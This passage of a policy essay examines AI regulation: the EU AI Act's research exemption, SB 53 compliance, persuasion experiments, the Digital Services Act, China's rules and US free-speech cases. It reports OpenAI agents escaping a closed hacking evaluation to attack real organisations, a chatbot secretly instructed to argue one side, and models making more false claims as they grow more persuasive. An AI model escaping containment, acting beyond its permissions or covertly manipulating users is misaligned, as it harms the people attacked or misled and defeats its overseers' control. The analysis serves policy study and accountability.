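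The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks hit any organisations based in the EU. An EU victim would make it easier to connect tests run in the United States with the risks the act is meant to prevent, but wouldn't settle whether the act covers the tests.

### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this means the Commission has no authority over the companies' tests. The wording supports that reading, since OpenAI's hacking evaluation was testing in the ordinary sense and one of the models was unreleased.

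The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to gather data. The agents reached the real world, but OpenAI meant to keep them inside a closed environment, so their escape doesn't fit that definition well. The exemption also makes sense as policy, because if every failed experiment could lead to a fine of 3% of turnover, a company might run fewer dangerous-capability tests and learn less about its models before releasing them.

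On the other side, Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The act's text gives this reading some support too. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as from its release or use. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before release, so the legislature evidently meant to cover some of what a developer does before then.

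A defender of the exemption could answer that Article 55 covers risks that enter a model during development and remain in the released product, such as a hidden flaw in its training, and not the safety of the laboratory itself. Both interpretations are plausible, and no court has chosen between them.

The timing of the attack may help the Commission. California alleges in its complaint that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI said the last meaningful attack was on 13 July. That suggests it began around 11 July, two days after the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. If Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was no longer testing that model before release. OpenAI could reply that the version it tested had its filters switched off, so it was not the version it had released.

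The Commission's safest case would focus on what the companies did after 2 August, when its power to impose fines began. It would be hard to fine OpenAI for an attack that ended three weeks earlier. But if in the autumn the company still had an inadequate risk assessment for a model on the EU market, neither the date nor the exemption would be much of a defence. The same applies to an incomplete answer to the October requests.

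### Is anyone complying with SB 53?

At the legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. She chairs the committee that oversees the law, so if she couldn't tell, most of the public couldn't either. The evidence needed to show compliance depends on the duty.

| Duty | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it |
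|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and transparency reports | The documents | Anyone can look |
| Follow the framework | Dated test results and release decisions | The developer |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | A list of what arrived and when | Office of Emergency Services |
| Report critical safety incidents | Internal incident logs, compared with the reports filed | The developer and the office |
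| Avoid misleading statements | Internal records, compared with public claims | The developer |

The office could easily answer part of the question by publishing how many summaries each large developer has sent. The counts wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor. Officials would know which developers to ask about missing summaries, though a missing summary wouldn't prove a breach, because a developer can choose its own reasonable schedule.

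Establishing whether companies follow their frameworks is harder. An investigator could take one recent release from each large developer, list the tests its framework required at the time, and ask for the dated result of each. Five releases with 20 required tests each would produce 100 results, which a small team could check in a few weeks. The wording of some frameworks would still cause arguments like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

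Officials checking incident reports could start with the 80 or more cases in which OpenAI lost control of its agents. They could compare each case with SB 53's definition of a reportable incident and with the reports the state received. If no case met the definition, OpenAI would have complied with the reporting duty.

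## Measuring AI's influence on public debate

Duties like those in SB 53 depend on something an official can identify, such as a missing document, a hacked company or a death. AI's influence on public debate rarely leaves such clear evidence. A chatbot could slightly shift the views of a million people without injuring any of them or costing them money, and possibly without anyone noticing.

AI can influence public debate without harming it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes manipulation, which works without people's full awareness or understanding, from rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people genuinely endorse their new beliefs. Researchers disagree about the boundary between the two. A workable definition is that AI harms public debate when it distorts what large numbers of people believe, or how they decide, in ways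 they don't know about or wouldn't accept if they did. By that definition, a chatbot that uses accurate facts to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory does no harm, however persuasive it is.

### Five forms of influence

Researchers have mostly studied deliberate persuasion, in which a campaign, company or government instructs a model to argue openly or covertly for a candidate or policy.

False content includes invented news and fake recordings. In January 2024, a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the state's primary. Investigators could at least identify the message and trace its sender.

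Chatbots can give slanted or inaccurate answers without anyone intending to deceive, and those answers can reach more people than a robocall because so many people use the same few chatbots. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, an episode described in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the claims were so out of place, but they would be much slower to notice a model whose answers on taxes slightly favoured one side.

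AI also makes it cheap to flood comment sections and public consultations with synthetic material. The problem is older than today's chatbots. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to a federal agency about internet regulation in 2017 were fake. Fake comments on that scale stop officials from finding out what the public thinks.

The slowest form of influence is a convergence of opinion or a loss of trust. People who write with the same AI tools may come to express similar views. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with suggestions from a biased AI system. Five minutes of writing this way moved their views by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. Trust can suffer even when nobody believes a fake, because a politician can dismiss a genuine recording by saying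 that AI made it.

### Why definitions based on injury and damage miss this harm

AI's effect on each person is usually small, but the total can be large. If a chatbot made five million people 1% more likely to vote for a party, none of them could show that they would otherwise have voted differently, so there would be no victim to sue the company or report the harm.

Most AI-generated content in public debate is lawful. A chatbot that argues for a tax cut breaks no law, and US free-speech rulings protect even many false statements about politics.

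A regulator would also need a baseline for how divided, well informed or trusting a healthy public should be. There is no agreed figure for this, whereas everyone agrees that a water plant should not poison anyone. A rise in distrust might even be reasonable if politicians had become less honest.

Finally, AI's effect on public opinion is hard to separate from other influences. If trust in elections falls, chatbots may have contributed, but so may television, social media, candidates and the way officials ran the last election. A hack is easier to attribute, because an investigator can use server logs to trace it to a particular model.

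### How frameworks have treated persuasion and misinformation

NIST's 2024 generative AI profile covers this subject under a broad category called information integrity. The category includes content that doesn't separate fact from opinion or fiction, content that doesn't acknowledge uncertainty, and content that could be used in large disinformation campaigns. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) still listed among its tasks the White House's instruction to remove references to misinformation from its main framework.

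The instruction names the main framework, not the profile, so the profile's information integrity category may survive. But NIST is unlikely to put much work into measuring something it has to stop mentioning in the main framework. The same list of tasks includes evaluating Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points and considering a formal guideline on evaluating deepfake detection tools. The government evidently thinks AI's political influence is worth measuring at least when it comes from China.

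OpenAI began tracking persuasion as one of its severe risks in 2023. Persuasion was the only category in which the company rated GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, above low risk, and that rating was borderline. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying it would handle the risk through its usage rules, which restrict political campaigning, and by investigating misuse.

The new framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Persuasion would almost never directly cause harm on that scale. OpenAI had a fair argument that a framework for catastrophes should cover only catastrophes, but excluding persuasion left no threshold at which a more persuasive model would require stronger safeguards.

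In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its risk framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. The company didn't say how many points of opinion change would count as substantial.

Harmful manipulation is also one of the four risks that the EU code requires signatories to assess. It covers strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. OpenAI signed the code, so it still has to assess this risk for its most capable models in the EU, even if its own framework leaves it out. The code doesn't set a number for this risk either.

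The table shows how far each document seems to reach. The entries are judgements based on the wording.

| Form of influence | NIST's 2024 profile | Google DeepMind's threshold | EU code's category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate persuasion | Partly, as disinformation | Yes, if the harm is severe | Yes |
| False content | Yes | Only as a means of manipulation | Only as a means of manipulation |
| Slanted or inaccurate answers | Yes | Only if someone exploits them | Only if strategic |
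| Flooding of debate | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Convergence or loss of trust | Partly | No | No |

The document with the widest coverage is voluntary for companies. The EU code has more legal force, but its use of the word "strategic" probably excludes a model that misleads millions of people by accident.

### What the persuasion experiments found

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, people rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then rate the statement again. Researchers compare their answers with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

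The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted people's views by about 9 points. The paper estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift views by 16 points, and by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

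Personalised arguments, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Training mattered more than size. Ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points, whereas two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

That is a problem for laws with a compute threshold. The researchers generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched the older version of GPT-4o. Training the small model took less than a hundredth of the compute set by California's threshold. The second model was a version of GPT-4o, which was probably above the EU's threshold but below California's.

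For a study of real elections published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk in late summer 2024 to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The effect was much larger in Canada and Poland, at roughly 10 points among people who talked to a chatbot supporting a candidate they liked less. The Canadian and Polish samples had 1,530 and 2,118 people (Science News, *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A smaller US test on legalising psychedelic drugs moved opinions by about 10 to 14 points (Smithsonian Magazine, *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*).

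These points measure support for a candidate, not votes. Science News reports that the chatbots rarely changed how Americans planned to vote. A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on a scale of support for Harris will still vote for Trump.

Newer studies compare AI with the people and methods it might replace. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who supported making illegal immigrants eligible for lower college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign-style video. The comparison somewhat favors the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation ran to seven turns.

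Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours on research, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points. The models won largely by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. A model limited to human speed and length only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

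The team contacted people again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

A change of opinion is also a poor guide to what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to sign real petitions or give money. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the models and instructions that changed the most minds were not the ones that won the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had opposed or doubted the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. A regulator who tracked only opinions could therefore miss a chatbot that changed no one's views but got one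 side's supporters to vote.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither conversation nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The British study was far larger and found conversation with GPT-4o 41% more persuasive than a written message, so its result on conversation probably deserves more weight. The two studies roughly agree on tailoring.

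### Persuasiveness and inaccuracy

In the 2025 British study, the models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The researchers checked 466,769 of those claims, mostly with another AI model whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They rated 81% as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. When told to rely on information, the newer version of GPT-4o became more persuasive, and the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

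David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told Science News that a model asked for a great many facts eventually runs out of good ones. Consistent with his explanation, one model made more false claims when the researchers told it to use made-up information, but it was no more persuasive. The false claims therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people change their minds.

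People are bad at spotting false claims. In the 2026 study with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether people felt their partner had lied (0.05). In the *Nature* paper, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones, even though the researchers told them all to stick to the facts.

More information doesn't always make a model more persuasive. Chen and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 to use facts and evidence reduced its persuasive effect from 17 percentage points to 13. A test of one model's accuracy under one set of instructions may therefore reveal little about other models or instructions.

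A rule against false statements would help by making chatbots more honest, but it would address only part of the problem because most of the claims that persuaded people in these experiments were accurate.

### The case that real-world effects are modest

In almost all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when people use one for their own purposes. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three US states use it for a month, then continued for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

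After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the chatbot's home page, but by the end 40% had still seen nothing about it. The eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, who had one openly persuasive conversation at the end, opinions moved by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a basic-income proposal, the two effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points.

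Users in the stealth group were slightly more likely to consider the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, so a company that tried this might lose customers. The researchers also made persuasion easier than it would normally be by choosing an issue on which few Americans have firm views and paying people to have at least ten conversations a week.

Other evidence supports this. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which only 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting. Users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Bengio and colleagues report that only around 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. They add that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, and that AI mainly reduces the cost of writing.

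This is a strong case against the idea that a company could secretly reprogram the public, but it is weaker on two other points. First, small shares can still amount to many conversations. At Anthropic's rates, a billion conversations would include about five million on elections and 100,000 requests for advice on how to vote. Those users raise the subject themselves, so a slanted model wouldn't need to bring it up. Second, Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A developer could train a model to be more persuasive, or tilt its answers on every political subject at once, although outsiders would then have more chances to notice.

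### Ten thousand votes

Suppose 5% of the 10 million voters in an election discuss it with a chatbot that quietly favours one candidate, and the candidate's share of their votes rises by 2 percentage points. The candidate gains 10,000 votes (2% of 500,000). If all of those voters would otherwise have chosen the opponent, the margin changes by 20,000 votes, nearly twice the 10,457 by which Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020.

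The 2-point effect is an assumption. If the effect were 1 point, as Velez and colleagues estimated for stealth persuasion, the chatbot would move 5,000 votes. The real number could be even lower, because people hold firmer views on presidential candidates than on basic income.

Proving that such a shift happened would be very hard. Suppose researchers want to detect a 1-point shift when support is near 50%. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The number of people they need in each arm of the trial is then approximately:

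(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 39,000

Detecting a 2-point shift would take about 9,800 people in each arm. Asking people about their views beforehand reduces the sample needed. Velez and colleagues did this, but their trial, with 2,566 people completing the final survey, could reliably detect only shifts in votes of almost 4 points or more. They estimated a shift of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That range includes both no effect and an effect large enough to decide many close elections.

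The effect is even harder to see in the whole electorate, where 10,000 votes out of 10 million is 0.1 percentage points. A trial that could detect a shift of that size would need two arms of about 3.9 million people each, which together are most of the voters in the example. A real election would also have no control group.

None of this would trigger the duties on catastrophic risk or incident reporting in California, New York or Illinois, because the chatbot hurt nobody and damaged no property. Assembly Bill 1's lower casualty threshold would make no difference. If the developer had ordered the slant itself, there would also be no loss of control or deception by the model to report.

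The EU's code at least requires a signatory to consider harmful manipulation before releasing a model. But the company would have to file an incident report only if someone showed that the chatbot had changed the 10,000 votes, and if that counted as serious harm to fundamental rights.

### Testing the chatbot instead of the voters

A chatbot's answers are much easier to measure than its effect on voters. Suppose a chatbot favours one party in 10% of its answers to a fixed set of questions, and an update raises this to 20%. Using the same statistical standards as before, an auditor could detect the change with about 200 answers from each version. Velez and colleagues recommend such audits because covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes.

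Comparing two versions also avoids some of the argument over what a neutral answer would be. The auditor still has to decide which answers favour a party, but only has to show that the answers have changed before asking the company why. The comparison wouldn't work for a model that had been slanted from the start. An auditor using test accounts might also miss answers that a chatbot gave only to certain users, such as those in one state.

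Audits can't show how many people saw the slanted answers, and only the company has that figure. If it disclosed that 500,000 voters had seen them, officials could combine that number with the experimental results to estimate how many votes the slant moved. At the upper end of the range that Velez and colleagues found for stealth persuasion, it could have moved as many as 18,500 votes, though it might also have moved none. That estimate wouldn't prove that the chatbot had changed the result. It would be a good reason to investigate an election decided by 10,000 votes, but not one decided by a million.

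## Legal duties aimed at influence on public debate

A company has little reason to volunteer how many people saw its chatbot's slanted answers. The EU has gone furthest in requiring companies to study and disclose their effect on public debate. The EU wrote its main law on the subject, the Digital Services Act (DSA), for social networks and search engines, but in August 2026 the European Commission extended the law's strictest duties to ChatGPT.

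### How the Digital Services Act works

When the Commission designates a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the company has four months to prepare for five main tasks.

1. Assess its risks at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to affect them critically. The four categories are illegal content, fundamental rights, harm to health and minors, and a category that *Mapping Compliance* (2025) quotes as covering "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes".
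2. Reduce those risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, such as changing how it ranks posts.
3. Pay an independent auditor to check its compliance every year. If the auditor finds faults, the company has a month to adopt the recommended fixes or justify refusing them.
4. Open its data. Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted can request internal data, and a wider group can get whatever is already public on the service. The company must also keep a searchable archive of its advertisements.
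5. Publish its risk assessment and the audit report, minus confidential material.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The act therefore has most of the parts of an enforceable duty, but it doesn't define civic discourse. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a company had properly assessed its effect on civic discourse.

### What the first risk assessments contained

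Companies published their first assessments in November 2024 and a second set a year later. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil-society networks Liberties and EPD, compares the two rounds for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X, and adds LinkedIn. In both rounds, companies mostly blamed outsiders, such as foreign governments and people running fake accounts. They wrote much less about whether their own ranking systems or advertising incentives made debate worse.

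The two networks graded five companies on four benchmarks, from "very weak" to "very strong". No company scored above "limited", the middle grade. The companies scored worst on whether an outsider could verify that their measures worked, with Meta graded "very weak" and the others "weak". If a company reported that it had labelled false posts before an election, for example, a reader would need to know how many people saw such posts before and after the labels to judge whether they worked. None of the companies published that kind of baseline.

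Both networks campaign on these issues, and they could judge only the public versions, so the Commission may have seen better figures. However, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* makes similar criticisms of the first round. The regulators' joint report on that round listed what companies were doing without judging whether it was enough.

### What the auditors checked

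Auditors under the Digital Services Act must give a company a negative overall opinion if it fails even one obligation, so the number of negative opinions shows little about how well companies manage risks to public debate. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, auditors examined 19 services in the first round, and only Wikipedia avoided a negative opinion. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that published reports received negative opinions.

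In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed a general assurance standard that grew out of financial auditing, under which they inspect documents, watch procedures and interview managers. These methods work less well for a recommendation system that treats each user differently than for a payment control that does the same thing every day. Solarova and colleagues suggest using simulated users and recording what the system shows them. They cite an earlier study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

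DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on X's management of systemic risk while the Commission was still investigating the subject. The large accounting firms were trying to avoid doing this. X then hired a different auditor, and AI developers in Illinois will also be free to change auditors.

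### What researchers could see

Outside researchers could check companies' claims if they had good data. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) describe how they tested the data available to researchers, using simulated accounts on Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They saved every post the accounts received, then requested the same posts through the companies' official research tools.

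Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because it covered only accounts with enough followers. Within weeks, 18% to 23% of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool provided only 32 of the 186 data fields the company sends to a web browser. The fields the two companies withheld mostly recorded their own decisions, such as demoting a post or labelling it as AI-generated. A researcher relying on the official data would therefore have trouble counting even the AI content a platform had already identified.

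Researchers can sue platforms for access to data. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that a Berlin court ordered X in February to give a research group its public data before the Hungarian election. The European Commission has tended to act later. In Romania, the constitutional court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election after officials alleged a covert campaign on TikTok, and the Commission opened a case against the company 11 days later.

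### The decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) gives three grounds for the fine.

| Duty | What the Commission found | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Don't deceive users through design | X let people buy "verified" status but kept the look of Twitter's old checkmark, which had meant that someone had checked the account | €45 million |
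| Keep a searchable archive of advertisements | The archive was unreliable and hard to search | €35 million |
| Give researchers public data | X turned away eligible researchers, took too long and banned them from collecting the data themselves | €40 million |

The Commission's staff could establish all of this by trying the archive and reading X's rejection letters, without judging anyone's opinions. The investigation opened in 2023 also covered whether X was doing enough about illegal content and information manipulation, but the decision doesn't settle that, so the first fine wasn't based on the act's vaguest duties.

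X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice announced that the US government wants to support them and said that theirs is the first challenge to a DSA enforcement action to reach that court.

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix the archive and open its data within six months. The Commission acknowledges in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) that the national regulators it consulted thought the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X has promised "appropriate volumes of data" but nobody has defined "appropriate".

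### ChatGPT's designation

*EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot under the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. These duties apply by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they have not yet produced any evidence about how ChatGPT affects public debate.

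It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that it rests on the 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, while many conversations involve no search. They think OpenAI might still have to assess ordinary chat as a "related system". If it doesn't have to, a slanted answer about a candidate would be covered when ChatGPT searched the web for it, but perhaps not when the model answered from its training, and most users wouldn't notice which had happened.

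Data access will also work differently for chatbots, because each answer normally goes to one person, whereas a post on X is public. The right to public data will therefore be of little use to researchers, who will need the vetted route to find out how many people received a particular kind of answer.

### China's public-opinion trigger

In China, a service's ability to influence people is enough to trigger the duty. The internet regulator and the police ministry issued rules in 2018 that cover services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability". These include forums, chat groups, livestreams and any other service that lets the public express opinions or could move people to take a particular action.

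The operator must assess its own security before launch and send the authorities a report. It must do so again if new features or rapid growth significantly change the service's influence. The assessment covers whether the operator verifies users' real identities, keeps logs of their activity and can stop banned content from spreading.

Since 2022, companies with such services have also had to register their recommendation algorithms within ten working days of launch. The 2023 measures on generative AI extended the assessment and registration duties to chatbots with the same capability. The measures also require adherence to "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert state power. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered.

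The 2024 version of the technical guidance requires a company to have at least 500 test questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of those the company samples. The company needs another 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

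This duty's wording makes it more enforceable than the DSA's duty on civic discourse. Checking a duty for the seven parts shows only whether a state can enforce it, so an oppressive duty can pass.

Being accurate does not protect a dissident under these rules. A chatbot that gives factory workers correct advice on organising a strike is better able to mobilise people than one that gives nonsensical answers. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together, even some that supported the government. Their data predate chatbots and much of the tightening under Xi Jinping, but the legal trigger closely fits that pattern. Identity checks and logs add to the danger because they let the police find out who asked.

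If a democracy copied this trigger, its definition would also fit trade unions, churches and opposition parties. The DSA's threshold is cruder but safer because it is based on the number of users, not on what they might do together.

### Labels on AI content

Labelling seems to avoid judging opinions, because a label can be accurate whatever the content says. The EU AI Act and California's SB 942 both require labelling from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed giving generators already on the EU market until February 2027 to add hidden marks.

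| | EU AI Act | California's SB 942 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Makers of AI generators, and organisations or professionals that publish certain output | Makers of generators with more than a million monthly users |
| Content | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| Hidden mark that software can read | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Required for deepfakes, and for text on public matters unless someone reviews it and takes editorial responsibility | The user must have the option to add one |
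| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, for each day |

SB 942 also requires companies to offer a free tool for checking whether their system made an image, recording or video. From 2027, large platforms in California must show users the origin data they find in a file.

AI labels could help with a fake recording of a candidate, which works only if people think it is real, but they do much less to limit persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI-written policy messages moved the views of 1,601 Americans by almost 10 points, and that telling people an AI had written the messages made no significant difference. Chatbot users already know they are talking to an AI, and a label doesn't reveal that the chatbot favours one party.

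Partial labelling can make unlabelled fakes more believable. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 images about an election are AI-generated and 80% of those are labelled. The unlabelled images would be 700 real ones and 60 fakes. A viewer who trusts the system would put the chance that an unlabelled image is fake at about 8%, down from 30% without any labels. The people most determined to deceive are also the most likely to remove the labels or use a downloaded model that never adds them.

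### What US courts allow a state to demand

The First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say as well as what it can ban. If a law requires a company to speak on a particular subject or convey a particular message, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. Few laws pass this test, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), in which the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no fee unless you win" cases to mention that losing clients might still owe court costs. Under this exception, a state can require a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the rule reasonably serves a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

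In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court narrowed the exception. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial topic.

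Two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and its neighbours, matter most for laws on public debate. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (August 2024), it blocked a requirement that online companies assess and reduce the risk of children seeing harmful content. The court thought this made companies give opinions on what was harmful. The DSA requires something similar of them in Europe.

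*X Corp. v. Bonta* followed in September. A California law required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and misinformation, and what they did about each. A trial judge had treated these reports as factual disclosures under *Zauderer*. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, finding that the reports would make a company reveal its views on fiercely disputed subjects, and ordered the judge to block that part of the law. It suggested milder alternatives, such as requiring companies to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining the removals. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the contested reporting requirements.

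*Kohls v. Bonta* challenged two California laws restricting election deepfakes. Christopher Kohls had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice. One of the laws, AB 2839, banned many deceptive videos of candidates near an election and required parody to carry a label in letters at least as large as any other text in the video. Kohls said the label would fill his screen. A federal judge blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 under the First Amendment. He also struck down the second law, which required platforms to remove such videos, because it conflicted with the federal statute that protects websites from liability for users' posts. Other judges don't have to follow a trial court's rulings, but they will probably find these useful.

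xAI's challenge to AB 2013 has gone better for California so far. The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI, IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. xAI argues that this compels speech and takes its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

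xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) listed the case as still at the briefing stage in the summer. The institute, which defends free speech, sided with California and asked the court to review laws on factual product information leniently. AB 2013 remains in force in the meantime, but the judge ruled only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

SB 53 probably falls between these cases. A developer's test results are facts about its own product, like the training data covered by AB 2013. The developer's judgement of whether a risk is catastrophic looks more like an opinion, although mass casualties are a less divisive subject than hate speech.

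### Vague duties and political pressure

EFF, a US digital-rights group, argues that categories as subjective as civic discourse invite politicians to politicise the DSA. In August 2024, for example, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, the EU commissioner Thierry Breton published a letter reminding Musk of X's duties under the act and warning about harmful content. The Commission said Breton had not cleared the letter's timing or wording with its president.

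Defenders of the act can reply that companies must also assess risks to freedom of expression and reduce them, including the risk of removing too many posts. Companies can also challenge decisions in court. When Republicans in the US Congress published the decision against X and called it censorship, Marsh and Seiling (2026) rejected that description in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. Their argument is stronger, because the fine concerned checkmarks, an archive and access to data.

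The reply is much less convincing about pressure that never leads to a fine. A company that receives a letter like Breton's can't point to a rule that says when it has done enough, so the easiest response may be to remove whatever annoyed the commissioner. Liberties and EPD want regulators to set clearer benchmarks, which would reduce the uncertainty. But if officials decided how varied a person's feed should be, they would be much closer to managing the debate. Officials don't have to make that decision to require companies to publish how many people saw something.

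### A duty to measure and open up

The draft below is for a US state, and its figures are illustrative. It would require measurements and access, and leave researchers and voters to judge the results.

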